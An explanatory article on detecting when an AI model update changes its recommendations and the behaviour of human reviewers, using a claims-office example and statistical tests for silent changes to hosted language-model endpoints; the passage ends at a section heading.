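# Detecting drift in AI recommendations and in the people who review them after a model update

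## How a model update can change both the recommendations and the reviewers

In many organisations, an AI system proposes a decision and a person approves or changes it. For example, a model proposes paying or refusing an insurance claim and a claims handler signs it off; a risk tool scores a defendant and a judge rules on release; an image classifier names a skin lesion and a dermatologist makes the diagnosis. The recommendation is the system's proposal, which can be a decision, a score or a label. The reviewer is the person who accepts or changes it, and an override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of human oversight as the safeguard that every regulatory regime relies on.

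Vendors often replace models and engineers often rewrite instructions. Either change can alter what the system recommends for the same kind of case, which is called recommendation drift. Reviewers also change over time in how they judge the same kind of case, which is called reviewer drift. An organisation that updates its model needs to detect both and tell them apart, but the figures it usually has, such as how often reviewers agree with the system, are poorly suited to this.

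### The decision chain

The system produces a recommendation for each case, and a reviewer looks at the case and the recommendation before issuing a final decision. The correct answer becomes known later, if at all.

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim usually finds out only if the claimant objects, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear some disadvantage. A wrongly paid claim produces no complaint. Monitoring software does not supply this missing information. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* offers accuracy figures only where the customer supplies ground truth, meaning correct answers from outside the model. Using the final decision as the correct answer would count every model error that a reviewer misses as a success for the model.

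A model update first changes the recommendations. Reviewers then see different proposals and, over weeks, form different expectations of the system, so their final decisions change too. If the organisation scores the model against those decisions, or trains the next version on them, its standard for the model also changes.

### Kinds of update

Here, a model update means any change to the deployed system that can alter its outputs. A new version with a name and a date is the easiest kind to handle, but the organisation may not choose when it takes effect. Microsoft lets customers set a deployment to upgrade automatically once a new default version appears; those who opt out must upgrade by hand, and their deployment stops working when the old model is retired. Some model names simply point to a snapshot that the provider can replace. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records on 24 November that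 "chat-latest" points to a new snapshot and that the snapshot will change regularly. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 family for production use instead. An office that had built on "chat-latest" would get a different model without changing anything itself. A provider may also change a model without announcing it, leaving the outputs as the only evidence of the change.

An AI's recommendations can change even when the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in the products around its Claude models. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before answering. Later that month it shipped a caching change with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. In April it added a line to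 the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, capping most final responses at 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression from that line, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line. The three changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API, so two firms using the same named model could have had different outputs in the same week.

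Changes to the serving software, which routes requests and turns the model's probabilities into text, can also affect recommendations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for one model to servers set up for a different configuration. The error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it. In a claims office, one handler could therefore get a run of poor recommendations while a colleague noticed nothing wrong.

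A model update can also move the decision threshold, the score at which a recommendation flips from one answer to the other. This changes the recommendation for every case whose score lies between the old and new settings. A new model can have a similar effect even if the threshold stays the same. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) compared two versions of a face-recognition model in a tool for identifying people in American Civil War photographs. At the same confidence threshold of 0.50, the old version returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the new one returned 20. A threshold that suited one version may therefore be wrong for the next, even though the configuration file shows no change.

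### Separating recommendation drift from other changes

Suppose the share of claims the model recommends refusing rises from 20% to 25% in the month after an update. The new version may be recommending refusal for claims that the old one would have approved. Or a storm may have changed the mix of claims, and the old version would have recommended refusing just as many.

X is the case, Y is the correct answer and R is the recommendation. P(X) is the mix of incoming cases, P(Y|X) is the probability that an answer is correct for a given case, and P(R|X) is the probability that the system makes a given recommendation for it. Recommendation drift is a change in P(R|X). The overall refusal rate is P(R = refuse | X) averaged over P(X), so it can change when either one changes, and a chart of refusals cannot show which did. A change in P(Y|X) may not appear on the chart at all. For example, if the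 insurer tightens its policy wording and the model isn't given the new wording, the recommendations stay the same but some of them become wrong.

Researchers do not use the names for these changes consistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) dates the first attempt to standardise them to 2012 and notes that new terms have appeared since. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) and *Frouros* (2022) use "data drift" for a change in the inputs, P(X), and "concept drift" for a change in the correct answers given those inputs, P(Y|X). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, uses "concept drift" for any change in cases and answers taken together. The distinction matters when buying or building a detector because, according to *Time to Retrain?*, many methods presented as detecting concept drift monitor only the inputs, so they miss a change in the correct answers when the cases stay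 the same.

"Prediction drift" is used even less consistently. Microsoft uses it for a change in the distribution of the model's outputs. Gallagher and Kisiala, in *Model Risk Management for LLMs*, written for banks, use it for a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs, and call changes in the outputs "concept drift". Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* uses it for a change in how much a given input contributes to the prediction. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*, the older version of the company's monitoring product has an "inference drift" alert that monitors the inputs. Gallagher and Kisiala's "prediction drift" comes closest to recommendation drift. Anyone reading a dashboard has to look up which two distributions it compares, and none of these definitions covers the reviewer.

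### How an update reaches the reviewers

People who work with a system learn where it is reliable. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, treat this knowledge as a mental model, which in its simplest form is a rule for when the person trusts the AI to be right. Reviewers build up the rule over many interactions and use it to decide which cases to check closely. An update can suddenly make it obsolete. For example, a claims handler who has learned that the model is less reliable on water damage than on theft checks the water claims closely and passes the theft claims quickly. If the new version reverses this pattern, she will catch fewer errors with the same effort. This can happen even when the new version makes fewer errors in total.

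How fast such a rule catches up is uncertain. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes whether a person's stated expectation of an AI changes at all after feedback from how much it changes when it does. A simple average combines the two, so a team whose average expectation is slowly becoming more accurate may contain a few people who have revised their view and many who have not. Feedback is scarce in claims work, which presumably slows these revisions further.

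People can decide differently under a new model without noticing that it is new, so an organisation cannot rely on reviewers to report the change. Mohanty and colleagues had 252 people, recruited online, carry out eight photo searches each, with the old or the new model assigned at random and unannounced. When asked after each search whether the model was the same as in the previous search, participants were right 48.87% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Yet with the new model, the odds that they would declare a match were 46% higher, and they spent about 17 seconds less on each search. Part of this difference arose because the new model showed them more genuine matches. The participants were also amateurs in a single sitting, so the experiment provides little evidence about how professionals change over months.

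Reviewers can also drift between updates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A change in reviewers' behaviour noticed after an update may therefore have begun before it.

Reviewers can make two kinds of error. Deference is accepting a wrong recommendation while it is displayed. It is the usual result of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, as when dermatologists become less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. Error adoption is making the model's typical mistake on a case where the recommendation is not shown. Suppose a model wrongly refuses claims in which the police report arrived late. A handler who accepts such a refusal has deferred, while one who has seen these refusals for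 a year and then refuses a late-report claim that came without a recommendation has adopted the error. Hiding the recommendation immediately prevents deference but does not correct error adoption. An adopted error would also outlast the model version it came from, since the handler may go on refusing late-report claims after the vendor fixes the model.

### A claims office with 10,000 claims a month

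A simplified example shows why the usual figures cannot separate these possibilities. A claims office decides 10,000 claims a month, each with a yes-or-no answer. Only a changed answer counts as an override, so a handler who rewrites the explanation but keeps the refusal has not overridden the recommendation. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a protocol for recording work shared between people and AI agents, makes the same distinction in its own claims-processing example. It also lets the organisation sort overrides by model version, which is necessary for a before-and-after comparison.

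The old model is wrong on 800 of 10,000 claims (8%). Reviewers correct half of those errors, 400, and wrongly overturn 92 of the 9,200 correct recommendations (1%), so they override 492 recommendations in total, a rate of 4.92%. After review, 492 decisions are wrong, including the 400 wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted and the 92 correct ones they overturned. The two totals match only because reviewers catch half of the model's errors.

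After the update, overrides fall to 3.94%. The table shows three situations that would produce that figure.

| | Before the update | Better model, same reviewers | Model no better, weaker review | Worse model, much weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 800 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Of these, corrected by reviewers | 400 (50%) | 300 (50%) | 302 (37.75%) | 304 (30.4%) |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 92 | 94 | 92 | 90 |
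| Overrides | 492 (4.92%) | 394 (3.94%) | 394 (3.94%) | 394 (3.94%) |
| Final errors | 492 (4.92%) | 394 (3.94%) | 590 (5.90%) | 786 (7.86%) |

In all three cases, the agreement rate rises from 95.08% to 96.06%. The office makes 98 fewer wrong decisions a month if the model has improved and the reviewers are unchanged, but 98 more if the model is still wrong in 8% of claims and the reviewers have become less vigilant. A manager who looks only at the agreement rate would see the same apparent improvement in both cases.

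To calculate the rates in the table, let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and w the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly overturn. The override rate is ec + (1 − e)w, and the final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. The office's log records only the override rate, so e, c and w remain unknown.

Checking whether the overrides were right barely helps to tell the two situations apart. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that organisational research has settled on the override rate and override accuracy as the two core indicators of well-judged trust. If override accuracy means the share of overrides that were correct, it is 76.1% (300 of 394) for the better model with the same reviewers and 76.6% (302 of 394) for the unimproved model with weaker review. The situations differ in the 9,606 recommendations that reviewers accepted, of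 which 300 are wrong in the first and 498 in the second, and nobody has a routine reason to reopen those files.

Published override rates have also been interpreted in opposite ways. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Most people take that range as proof that the alerts are bad, but *Learning from Disagreement* treats each override as a considered expert preference from which a system could learn. *Adoption Telemetry* adds that these figures are a poor benchmark for a claims office because they count dismissals of interrupting alerts, which differ from reversals of work delegated to an AI. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that near-total approval may reflect either a strong model or reviewers who approve recommendations without really checking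 them. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, but the arithmetic above supports the warning. A high override rate is not reassuring in itself either, since most of the overrides may have replaced correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

To find the model's error rate, the office needs to run the old and new versions on the same claims, with the correct answers settled beforehand, so that a storm or new policy wording can't affect the comparison. That would show whether the new model is wrong in 6% of claims or still in 8%. If it is still 8%, and reviewers overturn correct recommendations as rarely as before, they must be catching fewer of the model's errors.

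The fixed comparison would not show why. To find out, the office needs an unassisted comparison, in which reviewers judge some claims without seeing a recommendation and the office compares the results with their unassisted judgements of similar claims from before the update. If reviewers do as well as they used to on the kinds of claim the model now gets wrong, deference is the likely cause. If they were always poor at judging those claims, the new version's errors may be harder to spot. If they have begun to refuse late-report claims even without a recommendation, they have probably adopted the model's mistake.

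## Detecting that a model has changed without notice

A customer who uses a model through an API, which passes requests to a provider's servers and returns the answers, sees a model name and the answers but not the model itself. To check whether the model has changed since last month, the customer has to collect answers at two times and test whether one unchanged system could have produced both sets.

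Provider labels are a poor substitute for such a test. OpenAI's API has returned a "system_fingerprint" with each answer, which the company says identifies the configuration that served the request. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values. Dated snapshots, which customers generally treat as frozen, returned between 37 and 163. An alarm triggered by every change in the fingerprint would go off all the time. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

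### Why identical requests give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A lower T favours the top-scoring token, and at T = 0 the software should always pick it. A customer can remove this source of variation by setting the temperature to zero, if the provider allows it.

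Other variation remains, partly because servers process requests from many customers together in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds each intermediate result, a different order gives slightly different scores. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model can be fully deterministic for a given batch and still give a customer varying results, because the customer can't control which batch a request joins. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies variation in load, and therefore in batch size, as the main reason nearly all language-model endpoints are non-deterministic (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

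In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested four models small enough to run on a single chip. They found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. If a claims model answers "approve" or "refuse" in one token, its recommendation on a borderline claim may therefore change between two runs even though nobody has updated anything. A useful test has to allow for how much an unchanged endpoint varies.

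### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. These log probabilities reveal small shifts that the text alone would hide. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on them that needs only one token of output per request:

1. The customer sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the top candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of these.
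2. The customer repeats the request N times, and does the same again at a later date. Each set of N replies is a sample.
3. For each token, the customer averages the log probability within each sample. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the lowest value on that list takes its place, because the missing value cannot be higher.
4. The customer takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then averages these differences over all n tokens. The result is S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|, where ā_i(1) and ā_i(2) are token i's averages in the first and second samples.
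5. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in June and −0.62, −1.10 and −3.08 in July. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, so their average, S, is 0.10. For the permutation test, the customer pools the June and July replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes S. The customer repeats this many times. If the model is unchanged, the month is an arbitrary label, and the random splits should often give an S as large as the real one. If only 8 of 1,000 splits give an S of at least 0.10, the p-value is 0.008 and the customer has good reason to believe that something changed.

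A short prompt is enough to detect a change because most updates alter weights throughout the model, which shifts its output probabilities even on inputs unrelated to the update's purpose. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about 1%.

To measure how small a change the test can find, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark that consists of 58 altered variants of a given model. Some variants have had between 1 and 512 steps of further training on real conversations, either in full or by LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. Others have had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to them. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared their test with two others, using ten samples per prompt for each. One was a quiz of 100 algebra questions from MMLU,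 a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and the other was model equality testing, which compares longer passages of text.

| Test | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra quiz | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The intervals for log-probability tracking and the quiz overlap, so the advantage in accuracy is less certain than the advantage in cost. The cost figures use GPT-4.1 prices and assume one sample per prompt per hour, so a ten-sample test takes ten hours. Getting an answer within an hour would cost about ten times as much, which is still under $2 a year for log-probability tracking.

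The tests differed most on very small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of the weights, whereas the quiz required the removal of about 6% and model equality testing about 50%. All three struggled to detect LoRA training, which in the smallest model moved the weights roughly 3,000 times less in one step than full training did.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Because they could not know when a real change had happened, they set a strict rule. They compared each window of 24 replies with the next and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers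 might expect to be stable because anyone can download the weights.

No provider has confirmed any of these 37 changes, and some may be changes to the hardware or software, not the model. The researchers had written to several providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict rule would also have left smaller changes uncounted.

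None of the 37 was on the study's 19 OpenAI endpoints, although Ristea and Mavroudis recorded constantly changing fingerprints a few months later. Most of those fingerprints probably reflect server configurations that affect the answers too little for this test to detect.

### Tests that need only the text

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, so researchers have also developed tests that use only the text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the best-known one. The customer collects several completions of the same prompts before and after the suspected change, then counts the positions where each pair of completions has the same token. If completions from different dates match less often than completions from the same date, the model has probably changed. The test statistic is the sum of the two samples' average within-sample matches, minus twice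 the average match between the samples, so its expected value is zero if nothing has changed. A permutation test then gives the p-value, as before.

With 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected about three-quarters of the changes the researchers made. Those changes were watermarking, which leaves a detectable statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The researchers also used the test to compare 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights, and 11 of them deviated. On one writing task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. This comparison shows how faithfully hosts served a model in the summer of 2024, but gives little evidence of how often they changed it.

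Later studies found the test much weaker. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) measured its power to detect quantization of smaller models at below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, about what a test at the usual 5% level would achieve by chance. It also found large distances between instances of the same model, apparently because hosts use different serving software. A customer who compares an endpoint with its own earlier answers avoids much of this variation between hosts, though the provider may still change its serving software between the two dates. The weak result on TinyChange is less surprising, since many TinyChange variants differ from the original model far less than a quantized model does.

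#### Border inputs

A customer can make a test cheaper and more sensitive by choosing the prompts well. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which looks for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's most likely next token.

A low temperature makes small changes to a near-tie easy to detect. By the formula above, the odds of the first token against the second are exp((z_1 − z_2) / T). Suppose the two scores are equal and an update puts the first 0.01 ahead. At T = 1 the odds go from 1 to about 1.01, and the customer would need hundreds of thousands of requests to notice. At T = 0.001 they go from 1 to about 22,000, so the second token almost never appears. A prompt with a clear favourite is useless at low temperature, because it gives the same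 answer before and after a small update.

Rounding and the batch effects described above make exact ties common in practice, although they ought to be extremely rare. To find them, the customer sends many very short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that draw more than one answer, called border inputs. The researchers tried 1,000 inputs on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. The customer then records 50 answers to each border input as a baseline. Each later check requests only three answers to each of five border inputs. A single input would be too few, because three answers to an evenly tied input will all agree a quarter of the time by chance.

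On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.2 a year. Model equality testing reached only 0.61 at that price, even at temperature zero, and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT's $2.2 covers a complete check of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for log-probability tracking covers one request an hour, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints with B3IT for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of them, a redirect on 29 January 2026 of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The overall rate is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. However, the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, and eight events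 are too few for a reliable yearly rate. Even so, the two studies suggest that a customer of a hosted open-weight model should expect a change about once a year or more often.

#### Behavioural fingerprints and e-values

B3IT has to find new prompts for each endpoint, and perhaps again after each change. Stability Monitor, the system presented in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), uses the same prompts for every endpoint. It sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. Together, these lists form the endpoint's fingerprint, which is unrelated to OpenAI's label. The system measures the distance between each new fingerprint and the first one, then uses a permutation test to turn that distance into a p-value.

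Repeating a statistical test makes false alarms more likely. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a model that hasn't changed, so a customer who ran one every hour for a year would run 8,760 tests and could expect 438 false alarms. Collecting data until the p-value drops below 5% also leads to false alarms, because with enough attempts it eventually will, even if the model hasn't changed.

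E-values let the customer check after every fingerprint and stop at any time, which a fixed test does not allow. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the model has not changed. It works like the payout on a one-unit bet that the model has changed, and such a bet makes no profit on average if the model is the same. Multiplying the e-values from successive checks is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. If the model is unchanged, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many checks the customer makes.

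One standard way to convert a p-value to an e-value is e = 1 / (2√p). A p-value of 0.1 would not justify an alarm in a single test, but it gives an e-value of 1.58, and seven of these in a row multiply to about 25. Weak evidence can therefore add up to an alarm, but only after a delay. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between detecting a shift quickly and limiting false alarms for monitoring in general.

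In trials, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Leshin and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for long periods. That rate matters because they compare every fingerprint with the same baseline. If that baseline is unusual, it affects every later comparison, and multiplying e-values is safe only if each still averages at most 1 given the earlier results.

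They also monitored the open model Kimi K2 at several hosts in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint from another host, DeepInfra, set off an alarm. Asking whether an endpoint like DeepInfra's has changed is hardly useful, because it has no stable state to compare with.

#### A newer test with multiple-choice prompts

The newest of these methods is cheap enough for a small office. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of options such as numbers, letters or colours. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, so 50 answers to each of five such prompts are enough to tell models apart. A chi-squared test compares the counts for each prompt with stored counts from a trusted endpoint, and a formula then combines the five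 p-values, giving most weight to the smallest. Across 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the test detected nearly every case in which one replaced another. One check cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced.

The researchers designed the test for relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and may substitute a cheaper one. A customer could store counts from an endpoint today and compare them with next month's in the same way. But the researchers evaluated the test on complete replacements, so it is unknown whether it can detect a minor update to the same model.

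### Limits of the tests

A detected change may not affect any decisions. Log-probability tracking can detect one step of further training, which might not change any of a claims office's recommendations. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on a programming task differed. These tests are best used as an inexpensive way to decide when to check more fully whether a change harms recommendations.

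These tests do not identify the cause of a change. When Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. A new model could have set off the same alarm. Changing the system prompt or other settings can also trigger an alarm in the multiple-choice test, even when the model is the same.

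A test can also miss changes that matter to the customer. A provider could make answers shorter without altering the first token, which is all that log-probability tracking and B3IT examine. An office that sends its test prompts straight to the API will not notice when a supplier rewrites the instructions in the office's claims software. Its test prompts may also reach a working server while some of its claims go to a faulty one. Anthropic's 2025 routing error could have caused this. Sending test prompts through the same software and accounts as real claims reduces the last two risks.

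Limited access also makes testing harder. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, and only 23% returned log probabilities. During their study, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. That makes a one-token test more expensive. B3IT failed on two Amazon endpoints because they hide the model's reasoning, which includes the first token.

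A provider could conceal a change by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the old model, or by tuning the new model to answer them as the old one did. A daily request containing only the letter "x" is easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend making tests look like ordinary traffic by varying accounts, locations and timing, but they accept that a provider who knows the prompts can defeat any test of this kind. Chauvin and colleagues argue that concealment would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage the provider more than an undisclosed update would. This is plausible for large providers, but less so for an obscure reseller with little reputation to lose.

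The alternative is attestation, in which the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with a cryptographic record of the exact weights and configuration. Any change to either would alter the record, so the customer could detect it without statistics. But this works only if the provider agrees to it and sets up the hardware honestly. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the key-management systems needed to do this at commercial scale do not yet exist for AI.

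## Comparing the old and new versions case by case

When an organisation's model has changed or is about to change, the most direct way to find out how the change affects its recommendations is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results one by one. People decide the correct answers beforehand, and this fixed collection of cases and answers is called the reference set.

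### Building a reference set

A claims office would start with a random sample of past claims. The sample has to include claims where the handler accepted the recommendation, because a set built from overrides and complaints would contain only the errors that somebody noticed. For each claim, the office stores the input as the model would have received it on the day of the decision, leaving out later documents that would reveal the correct decision, such as a letter from the claimant's lawyer. Experienced handlers then agree on the correct decision without seeing either version's recommendation.

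A random sample will contain few examples of rare but serious claims, so the office may want to add more. Suppose house fires make up 1% of its claims, and it adds enough to make them 10% of the test set. When estimating overall accuracy, it should give each fire claim a weight of 0.1 and every other claim a weight of 1.1, which restores the original proportions. Adding claims also reduces the uncertainty about error rates in small groups. If a group of 50 claims shows no new errors, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 6%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is then roughly three divided by the number of claims.

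The office should test both versions with the software, instructions and threshold it will use in practice. If it plans to change the instructions at the same time as the model, it should also test the new model with the old instructions. Otherwise it won't know which change caused a difference.

### The flip table

Suppose the office runs both versions on 1,000 claims, each with a yes-or-no answer.

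| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, but 80 recommendations (8%) change. The new version corrects 50 of the old version's errors and makes 30 errors on claims that the old version got right. These 30 errors, called negative flips, are half of the new version's errors.

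McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. It uses only the 80 claims where one version was right and the other wrong. If neither version were more accurate, those claims should split about evenly between corrected errors and negative flips. With b negative flips and c corrected errors, the statistic is:

(c − b)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 400 / 80 = 5.0

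A chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.025 for this result, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 40 comparisons. If the office had tested each version on a separate sample of 1,000 claims, the same two accuracies would have given a p-value of about 0.08, because differences between the samples would have added noise.

Even the paired test can miss an improvement of this size. If the true rates were 3% negative flips and 5% corrected errors, a set of 1,000 claims would give a significant result only about 60% of the time. The office would need roughly 1,600 claims to raise that to 80%. A non-significant result also doesn't mean that the two versions behave alike. An update with 40 negative flips and 40 corrected errors has a McNemar statistic of zero, even though it changes 80 recommendations.

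Two other figures measure the new errors directly. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips, here 30/1,000 or 3%. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) credits this measure to a 2021 paper by Yan and colleagues. The compatibility score (defined in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*) is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, here 890/920 or 96.7%. The negative flip rate equals the old version's accuracy multiplied by one minus the compatibility score (0.92 × (1 − 0.967) ≈ 0.03). If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the office would expect about 55 negative flips (0.92 × 0.06 × 1,000) rather than 30.

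Real updates can change many individual answers while barely changing overall accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the questions were negative flips. The new version must therefore have corrected 10.44%, so about one answer in five changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

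When there are more than two possible answers, the flip table misses some changes. For example, the correct step on a claim might be to ask for more documents, but the old version recommends refusal and the new one recommends payment. The table counts this claim as wrong under both versions. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that such changes matter because users may have learned to cope with a familiar mistake. Their broader measure counts every case where the new version is wrong and gives a different answer from the old one.

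The office can also compare versions before anyone has settled the correct answers. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, proposes reporting the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions. This share is easy to calculate on thousands of recent claims. The paper notes that a changed outcome isn't necessarily worse, so people need to inspect the cases that changed. For yes-or-no recommendations, settling the correct answers to just those cases is enough to count negative flips and corrected errors, but not to measure either version's overall accuracy.

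People should also recheck the agreed answers for the changed cases in a reference set. If one of those answers is wrong, the table counts a corrected error as a negative flip, or a new error as a correction. Rechecking the 80 changed files takes much less time than rechecking all 1,000.

### Which claims get worse

The same 80 changes can look very different once the office breaks them down by type of claim.

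| Type of claim | Claims | Errors corrected | Negative flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 600 | 34 | 6 | +4.7 points |
| Water damage | 250 | 13 | 7 | +2.4 points |
| Theft | 150 | 3 | 17 | −9.3 points |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | +2.0 points |

The new version is better overall but much worse on theft. Only 20 theft claims changed, so an exact binomial calculation is safer than the chi-squared approximation. If corrected errors and negative flips were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would occur about 0.3% of the time. Because the office tested three groups, it should use a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by three, which gives about 1.7%, and 0.3% is still well below that.

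Handlers are also less likely to catch these 17 errors if the old version has taught them to pass theft claims quickly.

The office should also count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately. Suppose 24 of the 30 negative flips are wrongful refusals and 6 are wrongful payments, while the 50 corrected errors are 10 wrongful refusals and 40 wrongful payments. The update then adds 14 wrongful refusals and removes 34 wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal does more than about 2.4 times (34/14) as much harm as a wrongful payment, the update increases total harm even though it reduces the number of errors.

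Putting a cost on each kind of error is partly a moral choice. Abbas and colleagues argue that the cost of a failure should include the damage to everyone it affects. In a claims office, that would include claimants as well as the insurer. For harms that nobody can reasonably price, they recommend a maximum permitted rate, which should hold within each affected group as well as on average.

A shift towards one answer can be mistaken for a loss of ability. In an early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared OpenAI's models at two dates in 2023. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, cites their finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The well-known objection is that the test couldn't distinguish changed behaviour from lost ability. A model that can't recognise primes might answer "prime" every time before an update and "not prime" every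 time after it. On a test containing only primes, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 0% with no loss of ability. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but a claims office could make the same mistake with a reference set of only valid claims. A version that had become more likely to refuse claims would seem to have become worse at assessing them. Including both valid and invalid claims, and reporting accuracy separately for each, would distinguish a shift towards refusal from a loss of ability.

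### Separating real flips from random output

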